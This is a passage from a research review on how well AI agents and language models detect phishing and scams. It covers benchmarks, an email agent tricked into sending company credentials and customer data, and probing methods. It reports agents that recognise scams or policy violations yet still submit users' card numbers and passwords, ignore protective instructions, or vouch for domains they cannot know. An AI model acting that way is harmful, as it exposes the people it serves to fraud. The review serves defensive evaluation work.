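Stated reasons are generally unreliable, and there are other good reasons to doubt that explanation. When agents stopped, they often cited the same request but concluded that it did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Wu and colleagues also found no clear link between the user stating a budget and the agent going ahead after reporting a concern.

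### Recognition and disclosure in the same session

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models recognized scams without asking them a separate question. Its benchmark, Scammer4U, contains 91 scam websites and ten legitimate ones. Each agent had a user's personal details, including a payment card, a password and a social security number. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before running about 7,500 sessions with four models.

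They also varied the system's guidance, from none to an instruction to pause before submitting anything and consider whether the site was safe. The table shows how often critical data reached the attacker.

| Model | No guidance | One-line privacy reminder | Phishing checklist | Pause before submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% | 36.4% | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.0% | 47.7% | 38.9% | 36.1% |
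| Llama 4 Scout | 82.3% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 81.8% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| All four | 72.7% | 62.4% | 51.9% | 49.4% |

Roy and colleagues used another language model to find the sessions in which agents had called the site suspicious in their reasoning. They report that, under the instruction to pause, agents gave away critical data in 35.9% of those sessions, compared with 66.1% of the sessions in which they voiced no suspicion.

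Agents that voiced suspicion therefore disclosed data about half as often as those that did not, perhaps partly because obvious scams are easier both to notice and to refuse. Combined with the overall rate of 49.4%, the two figures imply that agents voiced suspicion in about 40% of the sessions where they disclosed data, close to the 45% of failures in which ScamWorld's agents had named a risk.

The suspicion and the disclosure occur in the same session, so the suspicion can't have come from a separate question. It could still have come from the instruction to pause, which tells the agent to consider whether the site is safe.

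Only suspicion that comes before the submission is evidence that an agent detected a scam and overrode that detection. The quotation in the paper's title comes from Llama 4 Scout, which wrote that the task seemed complete and that it strongly suspected a scam, but it had already submitted a social security number and card details. The 35.9% may include sessions like this, in which the agent became suspicious only afterwards.

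Roy and colleagues report that the agents leaked nothing on the ten legitimate sites, and infer that the agents do not simply fill in every form they meet. The result is weak evidence for this, because the benchmark counts a leak when data reaches an attacker, and a legitimate site has no attacker. It would be more useful to know how often the agents correctly completed the legitimate forms.

Scammer4U's leak rates are also far higher than ScamWorld's, where agents fell for only 2% of the scams that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. ScamWorld tested newer models. Some Scammer4U sites also contained injected commands, and following those is a different failure from misjudging a scam. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which difference contributes most to the gap.

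*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) found a similar split in models playing the seller in a marketplace scam. In 133 conversations, they recognised the scam and took the buyer's money anyway.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) controls the order more strictly. It asks a model either to judge a scenario as ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose the agent's next action in the same scenario. It focuses on cases where the agent could carry out an action that a policy forbids. A model could judge that the action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. This still happened when the judgement and the choice were part of the same run and the BLOCK judgement stayed fixed. These scenarios concern policy violations in general, so the result may not carry over to phishing. But it suggests that adding "Is this a scam?" to a mail agent's instructions might not be enough unless the instructions also specify what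 to do when the answer is yes.

### Recognition after the password is gone

1Password's benchmark, SCAM, is often cited as evidence that agents recognise phishing and fall for it anyway. Meller writes that a modern model almost always answers correctly when asked whether an email is dangerous. The evidence for this is a 2024 study in which GPT-4 identified phishing websites with 99.6% recall. GPT-4 is not one of the eight models in SCAM, and that study used different material. SCAM tests how models act during a task, but has no matching test that asks them directly whether the same material is dangerous.

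One of its cases is still more revealing than most paired results. Claude Opus 4.6, the safest of the eight models when given no extra guidance, received a link to a shared document. The address began with the name of the company's SharePoint site but belonged to another domain, com-docs.cloud. Opus opened the link, took the user's real password from the vault and submitted it. It explained only afterwards that the domain was a lookalike and that the page could be phishing.

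Nobody had asked Opus whether the page was a scam, so a suspicious question can't have prompted the answer. Opus could read the domain correctly, and the domain had been visible from the start. According to Meller, Opus analysed the address after clicking instead of before. This fits narrowed attention better than overridden detection, because Opus showed no sign of doubt until it had submitted the password. The page's response to the login may also have given Opus a new reason for doubt.

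Claude Sonnet 4 made the same mistake and never noticed. When the page failed to load, it submitted the password again.

1Password's security guidance includes an instruction to read the domain "before navigating, not after." With the guidance, Opus flagged the link while summarising the inbox and did not open it. GPT-4.1's safety score rose from 37.9% without the guidance to 96.2% with it. Four of the eight models, including all three Claude models, had no critical failures in any of their three runs.

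In another scenario, the user asked the agent to forward a colleague's meeting notes, which contained database passwords. Without guidance, every model forwarded the notes in every run and gave no warning. With guidance to read content before sharing it, six of the eight models caught the passwords every time, so even a consistent failure does not necessarily mean a model lacks the capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed in all three runs with the guidance, so it may lack the capability.

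1Password sells a password manager that such agents would use, so it has an interest in showing that agents are unsafe with passwords and that a remedy exists. Others can check the results because 1Password has released the scenarios and scoring system.

### An email agent that ignored a protective instruction

In the PhishNChips failures, the system prompt steers the model toward passing the email. The Varonis test includes the opposite case. Its email agent, Pinchy, ran on the OpenClaw agent platform and had access to a company mailbox. *Susceptible to phishing attacks*, a news report on the test, says the strict version of Pinchy's instructions contained explicit rules for detecting phishing and verifying identities.

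An attacker posing as the team lead, "Dan", wrote from an outside Gmail account and asked for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. Under both the generic and the strict instructions, Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database connection details and login credentials for the company's servers.

Urgency can't fully explain the failure, although Varonis argues that Pinchy put solving the emergency ahead of checking who had written. In another scenario, the attacker casually asked for the week's customer export to finish a presentation from home, and Pinchy sent details of 247 business customers, again under both sets of instructions.

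The agent, Pinchy, didn't investigate Dan, but it was much better at technical checks. When an email led to a malicious app that requested access through Google's real login system, Pinchy extracted the address the login would redirect to, inspected that site and stopped before granting access.

This failure to obey a protective instruction needs a different fix from the one PhishNChips suggests. Rewriting the prompt to require identity checks would produce roughly the prompt that had just failed. Varonis recommends controls outside the prompt, such as human approval before the agent forwards credentials or writes to a new address.

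Varonis gives no failure rates, so the same agent might have refused Dan in another run. Varonis reports that the agent's reasoning afterwards acknowledged the mistake, but this doesn't establish that the agent doubted Dan when it replied, because having just sent out the company's credentials was a strong hint that something had gone wrong. To test whether the agent could recognise the fraud at all, Varonis would have to show it Dan's email in a fresh conversation and ask about it, then do the same with an identical request from Dan's real address.

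## Measuring what the model represents internally

Reading the model's internal activity, unlike asking it a direct question, leaves the deployer's instructions in place. An experimenter can therefore look for signs that the model recognized an email as phishing in the same run in which it passed the email as legitimate.

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that uses the activations from one layer to predict something about the input, such as whether an email is phishing. The probe learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples, while the language model stays unchanged. The experimenter then tests the probe on new examples.

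Outsiders can probe only models whose weights are public, which excludes the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models in PhishNChips. Llama 4 Scout is probably the best candidate among the remaining models because, with the override permission, it caught far more of the domain-matched phishing and still blocked little legitimate mail.

### The test step by step

The experimenter first runs phishing and honest emails through the model under a neutral prompt and records the activations at the last position, just before the model answers. All the emails should have matching domains, because a probe trained on the whole PhishNChips benchmark could succeed by detecting mismatched domains, which would be useless on the Jenkins email. But the benchmark's 73 domain-matched phishing emails are too few to train on, since each position has thousands of activations.

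The next step is to train the probe on some of the emails and test it on the rest, keeping emails with the same story or link domain in the same set so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a topic. If a baseline classifier that sees only the words of the emails does as well as the probe, the probe may be picking up wording rather than a judgement the model has computed.

The experimenter then runs the test emails under the domain rule, applies the same probe without retraining it, and compares its accuracy with that of the verdicts. The probe has to be more accurate than the verdicts to show that the model represents information missing from them. The pooled verdicts on domain-matched mail under the domain rule had a d' of 1.27, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.82, so a probe with an AUC of 0.80 would not be enough, even though it beats chance.

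It also helps to record the output margin, which is how much more probable the model makes "block" than "proceed" before it picks one. The margin can differ between two emails that get the same verdict. The table shows what each combination would suggest. "High" means a measure separates phishing from legitimate mail well.

| Probe, neutral prompt | Probe, domain rule | Output margin, domain rule | Explanation it fits best |
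|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Overridden detection |
| High | High | High, but almost always on the "proceed" side | Shifted criterion |
| High | Low | Low | Narrowed attention |
| Low | Low | Low | Missing capability or missing information |

How to interpret the first row depends on the probe's position. If a probe can detect phishing from the activations for the email's words but not from those at the last position, the information never reached the point where the model forms its answer. That fits narrowed attention better than overridden detection. The last row is also uncertain, because a model may represent phishing in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

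### What a probe trained under a neutral prompt detects

A low score under the domain rule has another possible explanation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and its opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the correct move are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either.

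One model, a version of Gemma 2 9B rewarded for playing well, lied to every rival. A probe trained only on its ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on the rival conversations, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe had more training examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. Even so, its score shows that the information was still present where the first probe failed.

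A neutral phishing prompt has the same ambiguity, because "this email is phishing" and "the correct answer is block" are true of the same emails. The domain rule separates them by prescribing "proceed" for phishing emails whose domains match. If the probe's score falls under this rule, the model may no longer represent the phishing, or the probe may have been tracking the prescribed answer from the start. A high score is easier to interpret because the rule prescribes the same answer for every email with matching domains, so a probe that tracked only that answer couldn't separate the phishing emails from the legitimate ones.

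To interpret a low score, the experimenter can train a second probe on runs under both prompts. If the second probe succeeds where the first failed, the model still represents the information under the domain rule.

Training a new probe for each prompt is riskier than reusing one probe, because differences in the scores can come from the retraining. In Jayabahu's test of Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts, the new probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe trained on a reference prompt and reused for the others scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent effect of the prompts came from the retraining.

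### Information that reaches the output probabilities

Even without a probe, a model's output probabilities can reveal knowledge that its answers don't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, and the output margin between "yes" and "no" did so with an AUC of 0.89. The model tended to give "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid, but "yes" was always more likely than "no". Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

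In the 4B and 8B versions of the model, the probe outperformed the margin by only about 0.01. Similarly, a mail screener that passes every domain-matched email might still give "block" a higher probability for phishing emails than for legitimate ones. This would point to a shifted criterion, and an experimenter could detect it even in a closed model if the provider reports output probabilities.

The probe also scored 0.82 when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so its success came largely from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A phishing probe could likewise rely on quirks of the model that wrote the test emails. But probes don't always score well. On a maze task that was too hard for the model, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54.

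### When answers don't use what the model represents

A shifted threshold can't explain every gap between probes and answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and in the assistants their developers made from them by post-training. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families.

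In the main task, the models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. In other tasks, they judged whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and whether hotel reviews came from real guests. Laubrock calculated d' for the answers from the probabilities the models gave to the two possible words, so it could reflect differences between texts even when a model always gave the same verdict. The table gives the range across models.

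| Task | Probes, d' | Base models' answers, d' | Post-trained models' answers, d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI: chat messages | 0.95 to 1.80 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Human or AI: newspaper segments | 1.65 to 3.14 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Human or AI: textbook summaries | 2.36 to 3.73 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |
| Truth of varied facts | 1.64 to 2.28 | 0.81 to 1.94 | 1.34 to 1.97 |
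| Truth of negated statements | 4.31 to 4.54 | −0.88 to 4.54 | 3.10 to 4.54 |
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 2.5 to 3.0 | 0.06 to 0.52 | 0.00 to 0.86 |

The probes did well at identifying authorship, but many of the models' answers were near or below chance. A negative d' means the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The choice of threshold can't cause this, because moving it affects both groups alike. Simple word-frequency classifiers did about as well as the probes, so the models had the relevant cues but either didn't use them in their answers or used them the wrong way round.

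Post-training lowered d' on authorship by an average of 0.34, with a decline in 14 of 18 comparisons. On negated statements, it raised Apertus's d' from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54, although probes of the base model's internal representations could already distinguish true from false statements perfectly. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered these statements well.

Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on training data that included about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. Its d' rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments but fell to −0.58 on the chats, because the cues that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. In the Gemma models, a probe trained on newspaper segments also performed below chance on chats, with a median d' of about −0.5. A probe trained on ordinary phishing could therefore fail on domain-matched phishing even if the model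 represents both.

Nobody instructed these models to misjudge the texts, so a gap between a probe's results and the verdicts under the domain rule would not by itself show obedience. The gap would also have to shrink when the experimenter removes the rule.

The study also tested whether a prompt meant to change only a model's bias also changes d'. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were written by AI. The higher figure moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the models gave nearly every text the same answer with both figures. d' changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72. Small differences in d' between phishing prompts are therefore weak evidence of a change in discrimination. GPT-4o-mini's rise of 0.87 with the override permission is much larger,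 although its d' was calculated from verdicts rather than probabilities.

### Looking inside fine-tuned phishing detectors

The closest study of phishing analyzes the models' internals but doesn't use probes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a Mistral model to label emails as spam or legitimate. The training emails came from three collections: corporate mail from Enron, an older spam benchmark and more recent phishing. The table shows F1 scores on held-out mail from all three. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged emails that are spam, and a perfect score is 1.

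| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on all three collections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Bobe and colleagues used SHAP to explain Gemma's remaining errors. SHAP estimates how much each word pushes the verdict toward phishing or legitimate. In a newsletter that Gemma wrongly passed, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed toward legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Gemma seemed to have learned to associate a formal, professional style with legitimate mail. But it flagged a "Nigerian prince" email that the data wrongly labelled legitimate, so it could detect at least some obvious signs of fraud.

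Bobe and colleagues conclude that the model could understand spam but learned the wrong patterns from stylistically narrow data. That is a reasonable reading of Gemma's errors, but Gemma could recognise a crude scam without being able to recognise a polished one. Poor data also can't fully explain Llama's low score, because Gemma did far better with the same data. The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but all three models were trained with the same settings, and other settings might have suited Llama better.

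The quality of the data is uncertain. The fine-tuned Gemma model confidently predicted a different label from the dataset's for 18% of the emails, and people did not systematically check which label was correct.

The paper also identifies attention heads (components that move information between words) that respond to generic greetings, threats and suspicious links. It describes the head that responds to suspicious links as a direct causal link between a component and a security feature. But the researchers altered the emails, not the heads, so they did not show that the heads affect the verdict. They also kept the instruction the same, so the study can't separate obedience from the other explanations.

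### Latent knowledge in misleading contexts

Researchers studying latent knowledge test whether a model still represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually still recovered the correct answer, especially from the middle layers. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. As with the domain rule, a few words in the prompt changed the answers, but these models had learned the errors in training rather than following a written instruction.

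*Claim Laundering* (2026) studies a situation closer to a misleading instruction, in which models judge whether an agent's action succeeded and the agent's own record may falsely claim success. The models' scores tended to follow the record, although their activations held evidence of failure. On descriptions of phone screens, probes scored 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text. Probes trained on synthetic examples scored only 0.63 on real screen descriptions, so a phishing probe trained on generated emails may also do poorly on real ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly argues that probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise.

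A limited search found no published study that probes for phishing recognition under competing system prompts. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) is the closest work in email security, but it trains probes to detect prompt injection, not fraud.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

The main objection to probes is that they may find information the model never uses. A model might represent an odd link path only because it represents nearly everything about the text. The probe learned from labels that the path is a sign of phishing, but the model may never have made that connection. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show overridden detection, which requires the model itself to have registered the path as a sign of phishing.

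Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. The experimenter runs the Jenkins email under the neutral prompt, where the model blocks it, and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the same email under the domain rule, replaces the activations for the email's words at a chosen layer with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. If the verdict changes from "proceed" to "block", the domain rule had changed how the model processed the email itself, which fits narrowed attention.

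If the verdict changes only when the experimenter copies activations from positions after the email, the rule affected how the model used the email to form its answer. The model may have detected the phishing and the rule overrode that detection, or the model may have failed to collect the other signs at that stage. Copying the final-layer activations at the last position is uninformative because they already determine the answer.

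Laubrock used this method to compare models before and after fine-tuning, giving both versions the same prompt. For authorship, copying the activations of the text at layer 16 of 32 made no difference in either model tested, while copying those after the text transferred the whole difference in judgement. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the statement's own activations transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 and none from layer 20 onward. In Apertus, they never transferred more than 23%. A phishing experiment would therefore have to try many layers, and the result for one model might not hold for another.

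The same copying should be done with honest emails. If it makes the model block those too, it has transferred the neutral prompt's general level of suspicion rather than the recognition of phishing. The two system prompts should also be the same length, so that each word of the email has the same position in both runs.

A narrower version copies only the part of the activations that the probe uses. If this makes the model block phishing but still pass legitimate mail, and random changes of the same size do not, then the information the probe found can affect the verdict. This resembles the steering that Dong and colleagues used to shift the criterion on FLIPACT. The result isn't conclusive, because an artificial change may affect the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. A useful check is to remove the same information under the neutral prompt. If the model normally uses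 this information, it should start passing phishing that it had blocked.

The same limited search found no published study that copies activations between phishing prompts. So there is no direct evidence yet on whether the models that failed in PhishNChips represented the phishing internally while they followed the domain rule.

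## When the email does not contain the answer

Rewording a prompt or reading a model's activations can show that the model recognises phishing only if the email contains signs of it. Some phishing emails may contain none. Litvak argues that this is why some domain-matched emails still got through after the prompt allowed the models to override the domain rule.

### Ten emails that passed twice

Litvak reran the ten domain-matched emails that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast had passed as legitimate under the override permission, using the same models and prompt. This time GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each passed nine of the ten, and Grok passed seven. Litvak concludes that prompts alone can improve detection of this kind of phishing only up to a point.

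Most of that result follows from how the emails were selected. The ten were chosen because all three models had passed them, and at temperature 0 a model should nearly always repeat its answer. The rerun mainly measures how stable the verdicts are, and five of the 30 changed even though the test was the same. Litvak also writes that only Grok blocked any of the ten, which conflicts with the count of nine passes for each of the other two models unless their remaining replies were unreadable.

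The original run is better evidence for a real limit. Under the override permission, GPT-4o-mini missed 17 of the 73 domain-matched emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 31 and Grok missed 11. Ten emails got past all three models, compared with about one expected if each model's misses had fallen on random emails (73 × 17/73 × 31/73 × 11/73 ≈ 1.1). This overlap means either that those emails contained fewer clues than the rest or that the models share a weakness.

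Three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, each blocked 72 of the 73 emails under the same prompt, so each blocked at least nine of these ten. DeepSeek's result is weak evidence, because it also blocked 80% of the honest mail. GPT-5.2 blocked 36% of the honest mail. If it had blocked these ten at the same rate, its chance of blocking nine or more would have been below one in a thousand, so something in their text probably set them apart from honest mail.

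GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the topic, because it may distrust any unexpected business document. The benchmark can't test this, since it has no honest emails of that kind. Its honest emails fall into eight categories, such as receipts, newsletters and calendar invitations, and none of the categories is for contracts or proposals. Of the honest emails, 99.6% also refer to earlier contact with the recipient.

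### What the models could not look up

Litvak's argument about missing information is correct but incomplete. The models could not firmly answer the override prompt's questions about the domain, the request and the context from the text of the emails. They had no registration records or lists of reported domains to check. The emails asked the recipient only to review a proposal or read some meeting notes, and any request for a password came on the linked page. The models also could not determine whether the recipient had ever dealt with the sender.

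Some models invented a background for the domain. GPT-4o-mini described linqapp.com as "established and relevant to a contract/platform service", and Grok connected rededigitalchevrolet.com.br with Chevrolet Brazil's official dealer network. The models couldn't verify these domains because they lacked information, but that doesn't explain why they vouched for them. The prompt included a question about whether the domain was well known or obscure. A model that has never encountered linqapp.com can answer that from the text alone, so calling the domain established is an error of judgement.

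Models with too little information sometimes lean toward suspicion instead of trust. While developing the prompts, Litvak tried one that showed only the email's link. The false positive rate was 33%, because the models found signs of phishing in harmless links. Missing information can therefore explain why a verdict is unreliable, but the model's criterion and its prompt help determine whether it errs toward trust or suspicion.

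At least two of the ten emails did contain a usable clue. In the rerun, Grok blocked one because its link led to a .jpg image and proposals usually come as documents. It blocked another because the link led to a site's home page instead of a document. Both clues are weak, since honest companies send careless links too, but Grok found them without outside facts.

Only the links were real in the ten messages that Litvak calls "real phishing emails" with domains that attackers had registered. Gemini wrote the text, and Litvak constructed the sender addresses. Litvak selected links partly because they were on trusted hosting platforms, such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages, where anyone can publish a page. The domain of such a platform, or of an honest company whose site attackers have broken into, will look old and reputable in a lookup. Giving the model those results could make the phishing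 seem safer.

No condition in PhishNChips supplied the missing facts, so it remains untested whether they would have changed the verdicts.

### Instructions or missing information

Litvak's paper contradicts itself about the failures under the domain rule. It attributes them to instruction compliance in one place and calls them "informational, not instructional" in another. After the ten-email test, it makes the milder claim that the gap is "informational, not merely instructional", which allows for both causes.

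With the override permission, the eleven models passed domain-matched phishing 107 times, compared with 457 times under the domain rule. Changing the prompt removed about three-quarters of the failures without adding information about any particular domain or sender, although some models achieved this by blocking much of the honest mail too. Missing information may explain the remaining failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini account for 73 of the 107, and they also blocked the fewest honest emails, as one would expect if the remaining phishing emails look like honest ones.

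### Letting the model say that it cannot tell

PhishNChips makes models choose between 1 and 0, even when they have too little information to decide. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, published in November 2025, Ji and Kim let models answer "uncertain". They tested the models on 19,131 phishing websites and 243 legitimate ones, providing each site's address, a screenshot and its HTML. The table shows results for four of the six language models.

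| Model | Phishing detected | Phishing called legitimate | Uncertain about phishing | Uncertain about legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 70.1% | 28.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.2% | 5.2% | 29.6% | 30.9% |

Llama and Qwen detected similar shares of the phishing sites. Llama labeled nearly all the sites it missed as legitimate, while Qwen labeled most of its misses as uncertain. A test that allowed only two answers would have hidden this difference, which matters to anyone who could send the uncertain cases to a person.

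To find out why models misjudged phishing sites, Ji and Kim took up to 100 sites per model and type of error and had Gemini sort the models' explanations into one or more categories. When GPT-4.1 called a phishing site legitimate, it reported no signs of phishing in all 100 explanations and cited signs of trustworthiness in 63. When it was uncertain, it cited insufficient evidence in 93 explanations and a suspicious address in 61.

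A model's explanation that there were no signs of phishing fits both missing information and missing capability, because the model would give the same explanation if it had overlooked a sign. The uncertain cases are more informative because in most of them GPT-4.1 identified something odd about the address but called for more evidence, which also suggests a demanding criterion.

Ji and Kim attribute much of the uncertainty to HTML that they had to cut to fit the models' input limits. Input limits can't explain the uncertainty of GPT-4.1 or Gemini, which accept about a million tokens (pieces of words), because the longest page had about 115,000 after cleaning. But the cleaning removed scripts, styling and external links for every model, which could have mattered. Ji and Kim announce a rerun of the whole dataset with Gemini to measure the effect of the lost HTML, but the paper reports no result.

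It does report a test of added facts on two older detectors that are not language models. One of them, Phishpedia, compares the logo on a page with a list of brands and their real domains. Adding 190 brands to the list raised its detection rate from 35.2% to 43.2%, and its false positives fell from six to three, so missing information had caused about eight percentage points of its failures. In 95.6% of the remaining failures, its confidence was below the required threshold, so a longer list alone might not have helped much. The legitimate test sites belonged to the brands on the extended list, which makes the fall in false positives less impressive.

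Extra information can also make a model perform worse. When asked to name the brand that a phishing page imitated, Llama succeeded 89.3% of the time from a screenshot alone and 63.5% when it also saw the address. About half of its failures with both inputs were refusals to answer. So an added fact may be relevant even if it doesn't improve a model's verdicts.

### Systems that look things up

Several recent systems retrieve facts before the language model judges a message. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes one called SmishX, which checks text messages. SmishX collects the chain of redirects behind a link, the history of the domain and a screenshot of the page, then asks the model to reason about them.

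*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) compares SmishX with a new system that includes a tool for verifying contact details, running both on the same DeepSeek model. The new system caught all 287 phishing messages and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate ones, while SmishX caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 2.8%. The researchers had corrected some of the dataset's labels, but the new system also caught all 259 phishing messages whose labels they had not changed.

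SmishX caught phishing that imitated well-known brands but missed phishing that imitated lesser-known ones. This is consistent with the model lacking information, since it is less likely to have learned a small company's real contact details in training. Comparing the two systems still can't isolate the effect of the added facts, because SmishX already retrieved some facts and the systems differ in other ways.

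In most of the new system's remaining errors, the links had passed the verifier, and the detector then judged the whole message legitimate. These messages were probably spam, since the system missed no phishing. But the pattern resembles what happened under the domain rule, and a reassuring fact, like an instruction, can lead a detector to overlook other evidence.

Removing one component at a time would give a clearer answer. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) reports such tests for an agent that investigates suspicious links with five specialised tools, choosing each tool based on what it has found so far. According to the paper, the tests confirm that the agent needs both the tools and its memory of earlier cases. But removing a tool takes away both the facts it finds and the extra attention it draws to the link.

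### True facts, placebo facts and expert readers

A placebo fact separates those two effects. Suppose an experimenter adds one line to each email. In one version, the line gives the age of the link's domain, usually a few days for phishing and many years for legitimate email. In the placebo version, it gives the number of letters in the domain name. The figures below are invented.

| Added line | Phishing blocked | Honest mail blocked | d' |
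|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| Placebo | 45% | 11% | 1.10 |
| Age of the domain | 85% | 6% | 2.59 |

The placebo raises recall by 15 points but leaves discriminability almost unchanged, so it only makes the model more likely to label any email as phishing. The domain's age raises discriminability, so the model had lacked a fact it could use. Without the placebo, the experimenter might attribute the full 55-point gain in recall to the domain's age.

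If the true fact had no more effect than the placebo, the model might be unable to use it, or an instruction in the prompt might give priority to something else. Repeating the test with a neutral prompt would help distinguish these two explanations.

A line saying that the link is on a list of known phishing pages gives the answer away, so a model could copy it without judging the email. Domain age is a better fact to add because it still requires an inference, particularly if the set includes some honest companies with new domains and some phishing on old ones. The experimenter should also record the facts on the day each email is collected, because a later lookup may show that security companies have since reported the domain, which the screener could not have known.

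Another check is to have people who investigate phishing for a living read the text of the emails, mixed with legitimate emails on the same subjects, without using any tools. If they can tell the two apart and the model can't under any prompt, the evidence points to a missing capability. If they can't either, it becomes much more likely that the text lacks the needed information, although a model may still detect regularities that people overlook. The experts should be allowed to answer "can't tell", and their false positives count as much as the model's.

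Another model can stand in for the expert at lower cost. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on 189 phishing emails rewritten to evade detection. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 24 of them legitimate, GPT-4o eight and Grok-3 none. The 24 emails that fooled Sonnet apparently contained enough evidence for Grok to flag them. But Grok may well flag too much mail, since it had the lowest accuracy of the three (88%) on a balanced set of phishing and legitimate emails.

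### Unfamiliar attacks

A detector may also fail because an attack is new to it. The message can then contain all the necessary evidence, but the detector has not learned to use it.

Trained detectors sometimes work well on new attacks. *PP3D* (2025) describes a browser tool that looks for manipulative web pages, such as those offering fake software. The researchers trained ten versions, each without examples from one attack campaign, and tested each on the campaign it had not seen. Every version caught at least 99% of the manipulative pages at a false positive rate of 1%. However, several campaigns belonged to familiar categories, so the test mostly measures detection of new examples of known tricks.

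Older training data seems to reduce performance more. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) tested a web page detector on 6,000 sites, half of them phishing pages active in January 2026. The detector had been trained on data collected nearly five years earlier, and its performance fell by about 10%. Both detectors judge the web page itself, which a mail screener may not have access to.

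The share of phishing that a language model misses can vary widely between collections of email. In *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?*, GPT-5 missed 15.6% of the phishing in one set and 71.5% in another, and Grok 3 missed 4.6% and 48.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught nearly all the phishing in both sets, but without a false positive rate, this doesn't show that the emails in the harder set contained enough evidence to identify them as phishing.

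Attacks that adapt to their target have the same selection problem as Litvak's ten emails. Tan and colleagues' PhishOpt generates phishing emails using the target agent's own detections and mistakes as feedback. Any emails that get through show that an attacker can find a weakness in that agent, but not that the text lacks evidence of phishing, because the method favours whatever gets past the agent.

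Retraining a detector can help show whether emails contain enough evidence to identify them as phishing. *Every Character Counts* (2025) tests small detectors on phishing emails with altered characters, first after training on clean emails and then after training in which 40% of the phishing examples were altered. If a detector fails after the first training and succeeds after the second, the altered emails contained enough evidence, and the detector needed to learn how to use it.

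### Why repeated failure does not prove incapacity

No experimenter can try every reasonable prompt. If ten prompts drawn at random all fail, up to 26% of all such prompts could still succeed, at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). After 100 failures, the figure is still 3%. Real experiments provide weaker evidence, because researchers don't draw prompts at random and often try variations on one idea. GPT-4o-mini's low average recall under six general prompts gave no indication of how well it would do on ordinary phishing under the domain rule.

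A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) describes its scores as baselines under the selected prompt, not each model's best possible performance. Its models saw only selected fields from each email, not the full text, so some of their errors may reflect missing information. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, a rigid, structured prompt lowered Grok-3's F1 score by 0.23 compared with a plain request, so a researcher who tried only the structured prompt would have underestimated the model.

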